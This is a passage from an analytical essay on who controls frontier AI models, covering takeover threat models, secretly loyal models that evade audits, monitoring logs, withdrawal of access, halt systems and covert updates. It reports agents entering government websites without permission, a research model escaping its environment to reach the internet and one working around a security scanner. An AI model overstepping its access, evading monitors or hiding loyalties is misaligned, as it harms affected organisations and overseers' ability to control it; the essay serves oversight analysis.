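Amodei's reason for ranking companies last is also a reason to doubt that one could take over a country. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He explains that weapons have needed soldiers, who answer to the state, and that several rival firms supply the weapons. Robot weapons built by one dominant AI company would remove both obstacles. But he expects an automated army to contain hundreds of specialised systems, and thinks the company might be unable to keep secret control of them all while military inspectors looked for such sabotage.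 The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to decide how likely that is. A commenter on the forum version thought, with low confidence, that a company was very unlikely to achieve dictatorship without secret loyalties.

These are good reasons to think that a company would struggle to seize a country on its own. They are weaker when a government takes over the company, because the government has the legitimacy and force that the company lacks. They don't apply to an owner who only wants to slant what a chatbot tells people about an election.

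Sceptics can also point to competition. Veld (2026) observed that several companies were contending for the lead at the start of 2026, and he wrote a scenario in which the leader's two closest rivals are only a month behind. Rivals could check one another's models. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a plotter who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted the others, so a government could have several models review the same work and investigate where they differ. Davidson thinks even two independent companies would reduce the danger considerably.

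This protection depends on the rivals staying independent and close in capability. A single government order could capture several American companies at once, and they could then no longer check one another. One company's small lead could also become a large one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. According to the post on secretly loyal AIs, one company will more likely than not pull ahead.

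The remaining doubt is about when this threat could arise. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three of their dangers required AI much more advanced than existed then, and that singular and secret loyalties also required governments and armies to rely on AI. It is an open question how much of this still holds.

No state has replaced its soldiers with machines, so a coup that depends on robot armies remains some way off. The danger from exclusive access to AI is much less remote. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, proved that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence. Anthropic offers its successor, Mythos 5, only to partners it has approved. When Amodei wrote this, AI was already writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and in January he had thought it might be only one or two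 years from building the next generation of models by itself.

The evidence on secret loyalties has changed too. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that the deception developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. By 2026, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers could give open models secret loyalties that escaped black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs. These were demonstrations, and an auditor who can examine the weights and training data has more evidence to work with. The post on secretly loyal AIs also treats concealment as the least certain of the conditions for catastrophe, since a company can monitor an AI system's written reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a human spy's thoughts. Still, the objection now applies mainly to the most dramatic scenarios. It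 never applied to government orders or altered chatbot instructions, which need no new abilities.

### A test for each power

Because capture can come from several directions, whether the power to monitor, update, limit or withdraw a model works depends on who poses the threat. An outside user has no say over the custodian. A powerful customer, typically a government, also uses the model but can pressure the custodian or obtain special terms. The custodian runs the service and also uses the model internally, through its own staff and systems, often before release and with fewer restrictions. The test for each power is whether, against each of these three threats, it still works when the custodian does not want it to.

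An identity check at the start of an ordinary request may stop a thief who has no convincing documents. A ministry can identify itself easily, and can negotiate anonymity for its analysts if it wants to. The custodian's chief executive doesn't need a customer account. An engineer acting without permission is inside the company, but the company still wants its checks to work, and its internal login system may well catch the engineer. For that system to catch the chief executive, someone the chief executive could neither dismiss nor overrule would have to control it.

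## Monitoring: who is watched and who reads the logs

A login system records who used a model, but the custodian also needs classifiers and stored logs to learn what they used it for. Monitoring consists of these checks and the custodian's response to the results, which can be to ban the account, warn the victims or refer the case to the authorities.

Monitoring depends heavily on reading the logs across many sessions, and not only to catch jailbreaks. Someone who asks a model to look for weak passwords on a network may well own it. If the same account asks about thirty unrelated networks in a week, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

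Even then, a custodian sees only part of what a user is doing. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the provider of a closed model still has a narrow view of what customers do with it. Criminals and propagandists also use other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that some of them use different AI models at different points in their work, which leaves each provider with only part of the evidence.

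### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that Claude was being used to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities.

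By then the attackers had already broken into a handful of the networks. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and only the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran before anyone noticed. The company later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

OpenAI's best-documented recent cases concern propaganda. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned one group of accounts from Russia and another from Iran. The Russian operators ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know they were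 working for Russians. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI could therefore gain valuable intelligence by reading the operators' own account of the campaign, including claims that news outlets had picked up their false stories. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated these claims and found that stories placed in established outlets seemed to have reached more people than fake social media accounts had. But in most cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to produce the propaganda itself. The ban mainly took away their help with reports,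 so they could presumably go on publishing.

Detection seems to have come late here too. One of the Russian group's schemes, which involved a forged official email, dates from May. OpenAI may have banned the accounts well before it announced the bans in October, but the operators had already had time to carry out the scheme and report on it.

AI companies regularly report such cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the removal of accounts that promoted another supposed institute. A catalogue kept by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE lists 37 numbered threat groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the company. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam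 Operation* (2026).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. They decide which cases to publish, and they can't count the operations they never noticed, so nobody knows what share they catch. They also sell closed models and benefit when monitoring looks effective. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign omits the victims' names and the technical traces that would help other investigators look for the same attackers. But both companies admitted unflattering facts, such as intrusions that succeeded before anyone intervened. It is reasonable to believe that monitoring catches some determined outside users, including state-backed ones, often after the first harm.

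### When the customer is a government

China, Russia and Iran had no say over the companies that caught them, but a government with a contract can bargain over who sees its requests.

Who can read the logs depends first on where they are kept. Amazon's Bedrock already prevents the models' developers from seeing customers' requests. A ministry that runs a model on its own secure network can go further and keep every record on machines it controls. The developer's staff could then read the logs only if the ministry gave them security clearance and access.

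A contract can preserve more of the provider's ability to monitor use. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work at the US defence department. OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, it operates its own classifiers, and employees with security clearances stay involved. It says this will let it verify for itself that the department keeps to the agreed limits. But it published only extracts of the contract with the announcement, and the public cannot inspect classified use to check how well the arrangement works.

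Fortune (2026) reported a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the company's efforts to restrict military use of Claude, particularly for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A rule against mass surveillance does little if the company that wrote it cannot see whether its customer is compiling lists of protesters.

Suppose a cleared employee does see the abuse. Anthropic could report espionage to the authorities, but here the authorities are the customer. The employee can tell a manager, who can complain to the ministry, but telling a newspaper about classified work may be a crime. The company could refuse further service if the contract allows it and the government accepts the refusal. So the provider may detect the abuse but have nobody to report it to who is both independent of the ministry and entitled to hear about it.

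Reviewing logs may also come too late. Davidson and colleagues point out that later review helps mainly when a wrongdoer needs many harmful answers from a model. A reviewer could, for example, interrupt an official who spends months compiling files on political opponents. But in an army, one harmful action by an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Davidson and colleagues conclude that armies should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust than they were in 2025.

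### Who watches the company's own use

Employees of an AI company use its models daily, and some can use unreleased versions. Davidson and colleagues want companies to log this internal use and systematically review it alongside each user's role and duties.

Help with a coup can look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Suppose a chief executive asks an internal model for profiles of the legislators who oppose a merger, then for weaknesses in a ministry's email system, and a month later for a plan to keep the company's data centres running after a court has ordered them to close. A lobbyist, a security engineer and a lawyer might each have a good reason to ask one of these questions, but it is much harder to explain why one person wants all the answers. A reviewer who reads the requests together therefore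 has grounds to question them, even though the model may have had no reason to refuse any single one.

Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most serious insider threat, because executives may already have permission to use models without safeguards, or can demand it. They suggest that a company could offer such models only through an interface that records and monitors every use, or only when several people approve. It could also avoid training such models.

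Fine-tuning makes these controls harder to apply. Technical staff constantly fine-tune models in their research, and any run might produce a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests. The company could log every run and test the resulting model, but whoever fine-tuned it might be able to train it to pass the tests. Davidson and colleagues call for more research on this.

A developer's internal activity can go unread for months, as OpenAI found in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that some of the company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had used their internet access in ways it did not intend. In one incident in June, agents entered a New South Wales government website without permission and reached non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this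 on 29 September and, after a 48-hour review, told the state government and Australia's signals intelligence agency. The site was the sixth Australian government website about which OpenAI had sent such a warning since the start of September. The company contacted more than 100 organisations in all, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

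OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did, but finding the intrusion in them took about three months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026) reports that the review covers 50 petabytes of material and costs more than $500,000 a day. If even a thousandth of that material were plain English text, one person reading day and night would need about 60,000 years to read it.

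Software therefore has to do most of the reading. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the espionage campaign. That is sensible when the suspects are customers, but it is a weaker safeguard when they run the company, because they then control the model that searches the logs. A model with a secret loyalty to them might skip the entries that incriminate them.

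The incidents appear to have been accidents, and OpenAI disclosed them even though doing so somewhat damaged its reputation. They still matter for capture because the New South Wales government learned of the intrusion from the company whose agents had carried it out. An executive who had ordered such an intrusion would have had strong reason not to warn the government. Without a warning, the government might have found traces on its own servers, but it had not done so in the three months before OpenAI told it.

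Outsiders may also not learn of internal projects that break no rule. Anthropic began running a biology laboratory in spring 2026 and confirmed it only in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The company says human scientists do all the laboratory work and handle no pathogens that can infect people. Its announcement mentions no external audit or biosafety committee. Nobody has shown that the laboratory did anything wrong, but for several months a company that warns about AI and biological weapons was using its own models in biology without the public knowing.

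Companies also have a legal reason to keep fewer internal records. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a court could demand the logs and use them as evidence against the company. This makes the logs useful to the public, but a custodian with something to hide would prefer not to have them. Lawyers might advise even a company with nothing to hide to delete them.

Like the login system, an internal log can restrain a chief executive only if it is controlled by people the chief executive cannot dismiss. Those people also need a safe way to report their findings to people outside the company. Davidson and colleagues propose whistleblower protection as a backstop and want independent auditors to have enough access to verify what a company reports.

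### What the logs reveal about users

The same records can expose both criminals and dissidents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help discredit Japan's prime minister, which it refused to do. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on covert operations against opponents at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded from these reports that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

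If the positions were reversed, the provider would answer to that police force and the person editing reports would belong to an opposition group. The log would give the police the group's plans, in its own words, and perhaps its members' names. An automatic search for secret political coordination would work equally well on a foreign propaganda team and on a banned party, and the custodian decides which of them to look for.

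Even a well-meant search exposes many innocent people. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom run covert campaigns, and a classifier finds 900 of these but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 110 for each culprit it finds. Staff who investigate every case will read many private conversations about illness, work and politics. Further automatic checks can shorten the list, but these also require the company to analyse the conversations.

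Outsiders can obtain a custodian's logs through the courts without capturing the custodian. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep saving new chats ended that September. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The newspaper wanted evidence about its articles and was not investigating the users, most of whom had nothing to do with the case. A government that wants to investigate users can also go to court, and US law sometimes allows a judge to forbid the company from telling those users.

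### The Copenhagen dispute

In autumn 2026, a scientist raised the possibility that a custodian had benefited from its users' unpublished work. On 23 September, Anthropic announced a find in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and picked out a known type of enzyme that sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The row resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

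Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published the work. Team members regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. He called the two results "essentially the same finding" and worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what his team had shared.

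Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's description of autonomous discovery implied. He still decided to stop using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Anthropic also said its scientists had contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, although its technical report describes a second phase in which they directed Claude's analysis.

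A good innocent explanation is that other scientists had already identified the enzyme, and two groups searching viral DNA can notice the same repeats independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told The New York Times that many people in the field knew about these systems. No public evidence shows that Mestre's chats played any part.

But Mestre can't check Anthropic's answer. He would need to know which data went into the model, who had opened his stored conversations, and what instructions the agents received, and Anthropic holds all of those records. Outsiders can't compare his earlier work with the company's either, because he hasn't published his. An independent auditor with access to both sides' records could probably settle much of the dispute. Without one, users can't tell from a company's assurance whether it is honest, because a dishonest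 company would give the same assurance.

The dispute also exposed a conflict of interest over biological research. Anthropic now does its own, while biologists store unpublished work on its service. A rule barring Anthropic's scientists from user logs protects those customers, but the company that enforces the rule would also gain from breaking it.

### Keeping less and showing less

A custodian can reduce these dangers by deleting logs early. If it erases ordinary chats after 30 days, it will have no record of an August conversation to hand over in December. This works only if the custodian actually deletes its copies and no court has ordered it to stop. Users have to trust that the logs are deleted, and a captured custodian could secretly keep everything.

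Early deletion also removes evidence of wrongdoing. OpenAI found the June intrusion in New South Wales at the end of September. If it had erased its agents' records after 30 days, the records of the intrusion would have been gone by then. This is a reason to set different retention limits for customers and for the company itself. Private people have a strong interest in short retention, but an auditor might need to examine a company's use of its own unreleased models a year later.

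Privacy-preserving analysis can also limit what staff see. Researchers at Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries, describes each group and discards groups below a minimum size. An analyst might learn, without reading any conversations, that several thousand people asked for help with tax forms, or that a cluster of accounts was producing near-identical political comments.

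This protects users from a curious employee and lets an honest custodian study misuse while reading far fewer private chats. It gives users less protection from a custodian that wants to find someone. The company still has the original conversations until it deletes them. Somebody must also be able to trace a suspicious pattern back to an account in order to ban it, and whoever runs the system can trace a cluster of protest organisers in the same way.

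The technique may be more useful for watching the custodian. Davidson and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could question an AI system that reads a company's confidential records but cannot leak them. An auditor might ask whether anyone had used a model without safeguards, how often, and for what work, without seeing any trade secrets. This would weaken the company's best excuse for keeping auditors away from its internal logs. The auditor would still need a way to confirm that the company had supplied all the records, including its chief executive's.

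## Withdrawing and limiting access

Monitoring protects the public only if somebody acts on what it finds, and the strongest action is to end the user's access. Access is revocable when someone else can cut off a user's outputs without the user's agreement or help. Access to a closed model is normally revocable because every output comes from a machine that the custodian or its host controls.

A provider can withdraw even customised versions of a closed model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through their service, and researchers have used such a service to remove a model's safety training. Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect this attack and revoke the altered model.

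### What a custodian can withdraw

A ban on a single account takes effect quickly and doesn't affect other users, but the banned user may return under a new name with another credit card. A custodian can also block a whole country by checking customers' internet addresses, billing details or corporate ownership. These checks are imperfect, and none reveals a user's nationality, which is why the US government's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to cut off everybody.

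Withdrawing a model version is the surest of these measures, since the custodian doesn't need to know anything about the users. It also harms honest users the most, because both the bank's programmer and the thief lose access.

A narrower option is to withdraw one capability. Fable 5's classifiers do this when they divert a request about cyberattacks to a weaker model and leave the user free to ask about anything else. (Retraining the model so that it no longer has the ability is an update, which is a separate power.)

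A custodian can also stop its own jobs, such as a training run or an AI agent working for one of its researchers. These have no customer account to ban, so someone has to halt the process itself.

Rate limits withdraw part of a user's access, and they are most useful before anyone has noticed a problem. If a user can send at most L requests a day, and the custodian takes D days to detect misuse and S days to stop it, the user gets at most L × (D + S) answers. Halving the limit reduces this maximum as much as halving the total delay.

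At Fable 5's launch price, a customer on the lowest tier who spent the whole $500 monthly limit on output would get 10 million tokens, or several million words. That is more than enough for one dangerous recipe but very little for a rival trying to copy the model by distillation. An attacker can multiply the limit by opening more accounts, and a ministry that negotiates its own terms may face no effective limit.

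Companies also limit access for commercial reasons. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier in September 2026 to preserve capacity for existing ones. There is no reason to doubt this explanation, but outsiders can't easily check claims about capacity, so a custodian that wanted to slow down a particular customer could give the same explanation.

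### What a ban leaves behind

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, which stopped the criminal from using Claude against more victims, but the criminal still had the stolen data and whatever they had learned from Claude about stealing it.

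Withdrawal affects only future outputs. People keep the techniques they have already learned from the model and the programs it has written for them, and a stolen copy of the weights still works. Withdrawal is therefore most useful against people who need a model's help for months, and does little to stop someone who already has the one answer they needed.

### Stopping the custodian's own jobs

In September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models used a mistake in how its environment was set up to get some access to the internet, and the company's monitoring caught it. OpenAI responded by pausing both the training and the evaluation of its strongest models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

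TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the company's safeguards from research to release, including a central halt system that OpenAI's *Control Room* describes in more detail. The system connects to every job that runs a model in the company's research infrastructure and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. This design addresses the kind of failure that occurred in September, when a broken shutdown left the model running.

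The difference in speed is large. An agent that took three actions a second would take about 100 in 35 seconds, but 27,000 in two and a half hours.

But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how the company made that decision at the time. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If a model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone gave the order. By November the system also paused work automatically if a research model reached the internet.

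Under the August rule, staff who are still unsure after half an hour should stop the job, which is a sensible default. But for capture, it matters more who can restart the job. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models, leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The framework covers safeguards in general, not individual halt orders, but it gives leadership authority over the safety advisers.

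OpenAI also decides when a pause should end. It promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the company announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after the pause had ended. In its framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to have a policy of this kind.

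These pauses deserve to be taken seriously, because the companies were competing hard and the delays were expensive. Over the summer OpenAI had already stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also paused internal deployment of a model that had deliberately worked around a security scanner. Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that Anthropic interrupted some of its work too.

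But in all these cases the danger came from a model, and the company's leaders were willing to stop it. Suppose instead that a chief executive is using an internal model to plan how to defy a court order, and an on-call engineer halts the job. The chief executive could order a restart, replace the engineer, or run the job on machines that Control Room doesn't cover. A system that stops output when it breaks wouldn't prevent this, because it would still be working normally.

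The halt would last only if someone the chief executive doesn't employ controlled the restart. Amodei has suggested something similar for fully autonomous weapons, with a legal review panel or the courts holding an "off switch". The jobs AI companies run internally could have one too, though a judge would still depend on engineers to connect the switch and leave it connected. The Kill Switch Act, a US bill, was still before Congress when Forkast covered OpenAI's first pause in August 2026.

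### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Cloud companies had to decide whether to withdraw services from a government before most AI developers did. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft, which forbids customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence supported parts of the report. By then Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

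In this case, an honest custodian did withdraw services from a state. But Microsoft had not discovered the surveillance through its own monitoring. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith said the investigators had relied on Microsoft's business records and had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for its privacy. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain.

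Microsoft also acted late, disabling the services seven weeks after the first article. According to the Guardian, the unit appeared to have moved its archive of up to 8,000 terabytes out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of that article. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. By the time Microsoft disabled the services, the unit had probably avoided the most damaging consequence, losing its data.

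Losing a leading AI model could hurt a military customer more than losing storage, which several companies sell, but only if nobody else offers a comparable model. Microsoft also risked less than some custodians would. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it had no authority over Microsoft's headquarters, and Microsoft still provided it with other services, including cybersecurity.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

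Anthropic's dispute was with its own government. The company supplied Claude to the US defence department but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It said it had no interest in either of the prohibited uses, but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do within the law.

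That objection has some force, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. On 26 February, Amodei replied that the company could not in good conscience agree. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life. If the law permits the government to buy and analyse those records, a promise to use Claude only lawfully doesn't rule out mass surveillance.

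On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government could simply have ended the contract instead. The law behind the designation is aimed mainly at suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage, and the designation can bar defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Before the deadline, officials had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

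Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and Hegseth's action against the company. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Anthropic remained shut out of defence contracts but had temporary protection for its work with other agencies. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

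The litigation also raised the question of whether Anthropic could withdraw Claude. Government lawyers argued that the company might disable or alter the model during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch and could not reach Claude once it was running on the government's classified systems. If so, the department had a closed model that its developer could not recall. Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next version, but it could not stop the department from misusing the version already installed.

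Refusing the department's terms brought the disagreement into the open and gave a judge the chance to examine what the government had done, but it didn't deprive the department of advanced AI. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order, although it said its contract contained similar limits. An honest custodian that refuses its own government's terms may lose the customer to a competitor, and a less principled competitor might accept worse terms without telling anyone.

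### Denial of access as a weapon

The people who control a captured custodian will keep their own access to its models, and they can cut off their opponents. Companies already limit access for ordinary competitive reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding software, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Few people would expect a company to supply its main rival's new subsidiary, and Windsurf could still offer other models. But a captured custodian could act just as quickly against a newspaper that was investigating it.

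A government can use a custodian to cut off far more people, as the US government did with its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic objected, but this did not delay the shutdown by even a day. The government's stated concern was security, but an official could send a similar order to punish one country over a trade dispute.

Rate limits would be harder to notice. A custodian could slow an opposition party's requests during an election campaign, blame heavy demand, and restore normal service after the vote. The party might suspect interference but would struggle to prove it, because the custodian would hold the records of how much capacity it had.

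The damage from any of these measures depends on how much better the withdrawn model is than the alternatives. Losing a model is a nuisance when other companies sell equally good ones, but if only one model can find the flaws in a hospital's software before attackers do, its custodian can put the hospital at risk by closing an account.

Amodei proposes that anyone facing regulatory or legal action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use in that action. This would help some of the people who lose access, such as a newspaper that the government is suing. It would not help a newspaper whose only dispute was with an AI company, and a government that ignored other legal rights might ignore this one.

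### Who can cut off the custodian

Supporters of closed custody can reply that the custodian depends on other organisations too. It needs chips, electricity and often a cloud company's data centres, and it has to obey the courts. Any of these suppliers, or a court, could in principle force a captured company to stop.

Courts have the clearest authority. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, and EconoTimes reports that the state wants a court order requiring safeguards. Legal pressure can also reverse a withdrawal. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft has a large stake, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored its services within days.

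Nayara knew that it had lost its email, and Microsoft wanted to keep doing business in India. Someone harmed by a company's secret internal use of a model might not know there was anything to sue over. Even if they did, most of the evidence would be in the company's own logs. Courts are also slow compared with AI. Anthropic obtained its injunction in 17 days, which is fast for a lawsuit, but an agent could do a great deal in that time.

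Cloud hosts can act much faster, because they control the machines. If the leaders of an AI company started using a rented data centre to attack government networks, the host could disconnect the machines within minutes of finding out. But the host might hesitate to act on a suspicion. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would lose a large customer and part of the value of its investment by cutting the company off. Google runs its own models in its own data centres, so it has no outside host to restrain it.

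Chip suppliers have less immediate power. A manufacturer can refuse to sell more chips, which can stop a custodian from expanding. But the custodian's existing chips will keep working, and the manufacturer normally cannot recall them.

An electricity company could stop those chips at once, unless the custodian generates its own power. Elon Musk's company xAI has run gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, so an AI company can at least reduce its dependence on the grid. Cutting the power would also stop hospitals and businesses from using the model, along with the executives who are misusing it. A utility would probably need a court order first, and a judge is unlikely to grant one because a chatbot favours one politician.

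These outside powers protect best against company leaders who act alone and whose plans are discovered early. They are weaker when the state has captured the custodian, because the host, the chip supplier and the electricity company may all have to obey the same government. Officials who threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic could also threaten a cloud company that tried to switch off a model they wanted to keep.

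## Updating a model after release

A custodian that finds a fault in a closed model can correct it without shutting the model down. If someone publishes a jailbreak on Monday, the developer may be able to adjust the model or the programs around it by Tuesday, so that the jailbreak stops working for every outside user at once. Users don't have to install anything or agree to the change, and they often can't tell that it has happened.

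### What the custodian can change

The reply to a message depends on at least four layers of the service, and the custodian can change each one separately.

The system prompt is the easiest part of a chatbot to change. It is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the service places before whatever the user types. It may set the chatbot's tone or restrict certain subjects. An employee can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. Most users never see it, though some manage to get a chatbot to repeat it.

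The custodian can also adjust the classifiers that filter requests and replies. Users tend to notice a stricter filter because it blocks them, but they are less likely to notice a looser one. If the custodian loosens the filter for a single customer, other customers won't see the change at all.

Routing determines which model answers a request. Fable 5 displays a notice when it passes a request to a weaker model, but a service could omit the notice. A regular user might then suspect a switch from a clumsier answer, although even a good model sometimes gives clumsy answers.

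The custodian can also retrain the model or serve a different one under the same name. Regular users soon notice a new personality. If the retraining affects only one subject, they will notice only if they ask about that subject and remember the old model's answers.

A developer can also alter a model as it runs, without changing its main weights. The developer can add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or attach a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose.

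Anthropic listed both techniques, along with changes to the prompt, when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the passage on his blog (2026). If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, the service would make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

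Hiding a safeguard has a security advantage, since an attacker who sees a refusal can try different wording. But a researcher whose harmless request set off the hidden safeguard would get a worse answer and not know to complain. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers objected within hours and that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. A changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new description on 11 June. The critics had learned of the policy from a paragraph in that 319-page document, so the episode counts in favour of Anthropic's disclosure but doesn't show that anyone could have detected the weaker answers without it.

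### Repairing a flattering model

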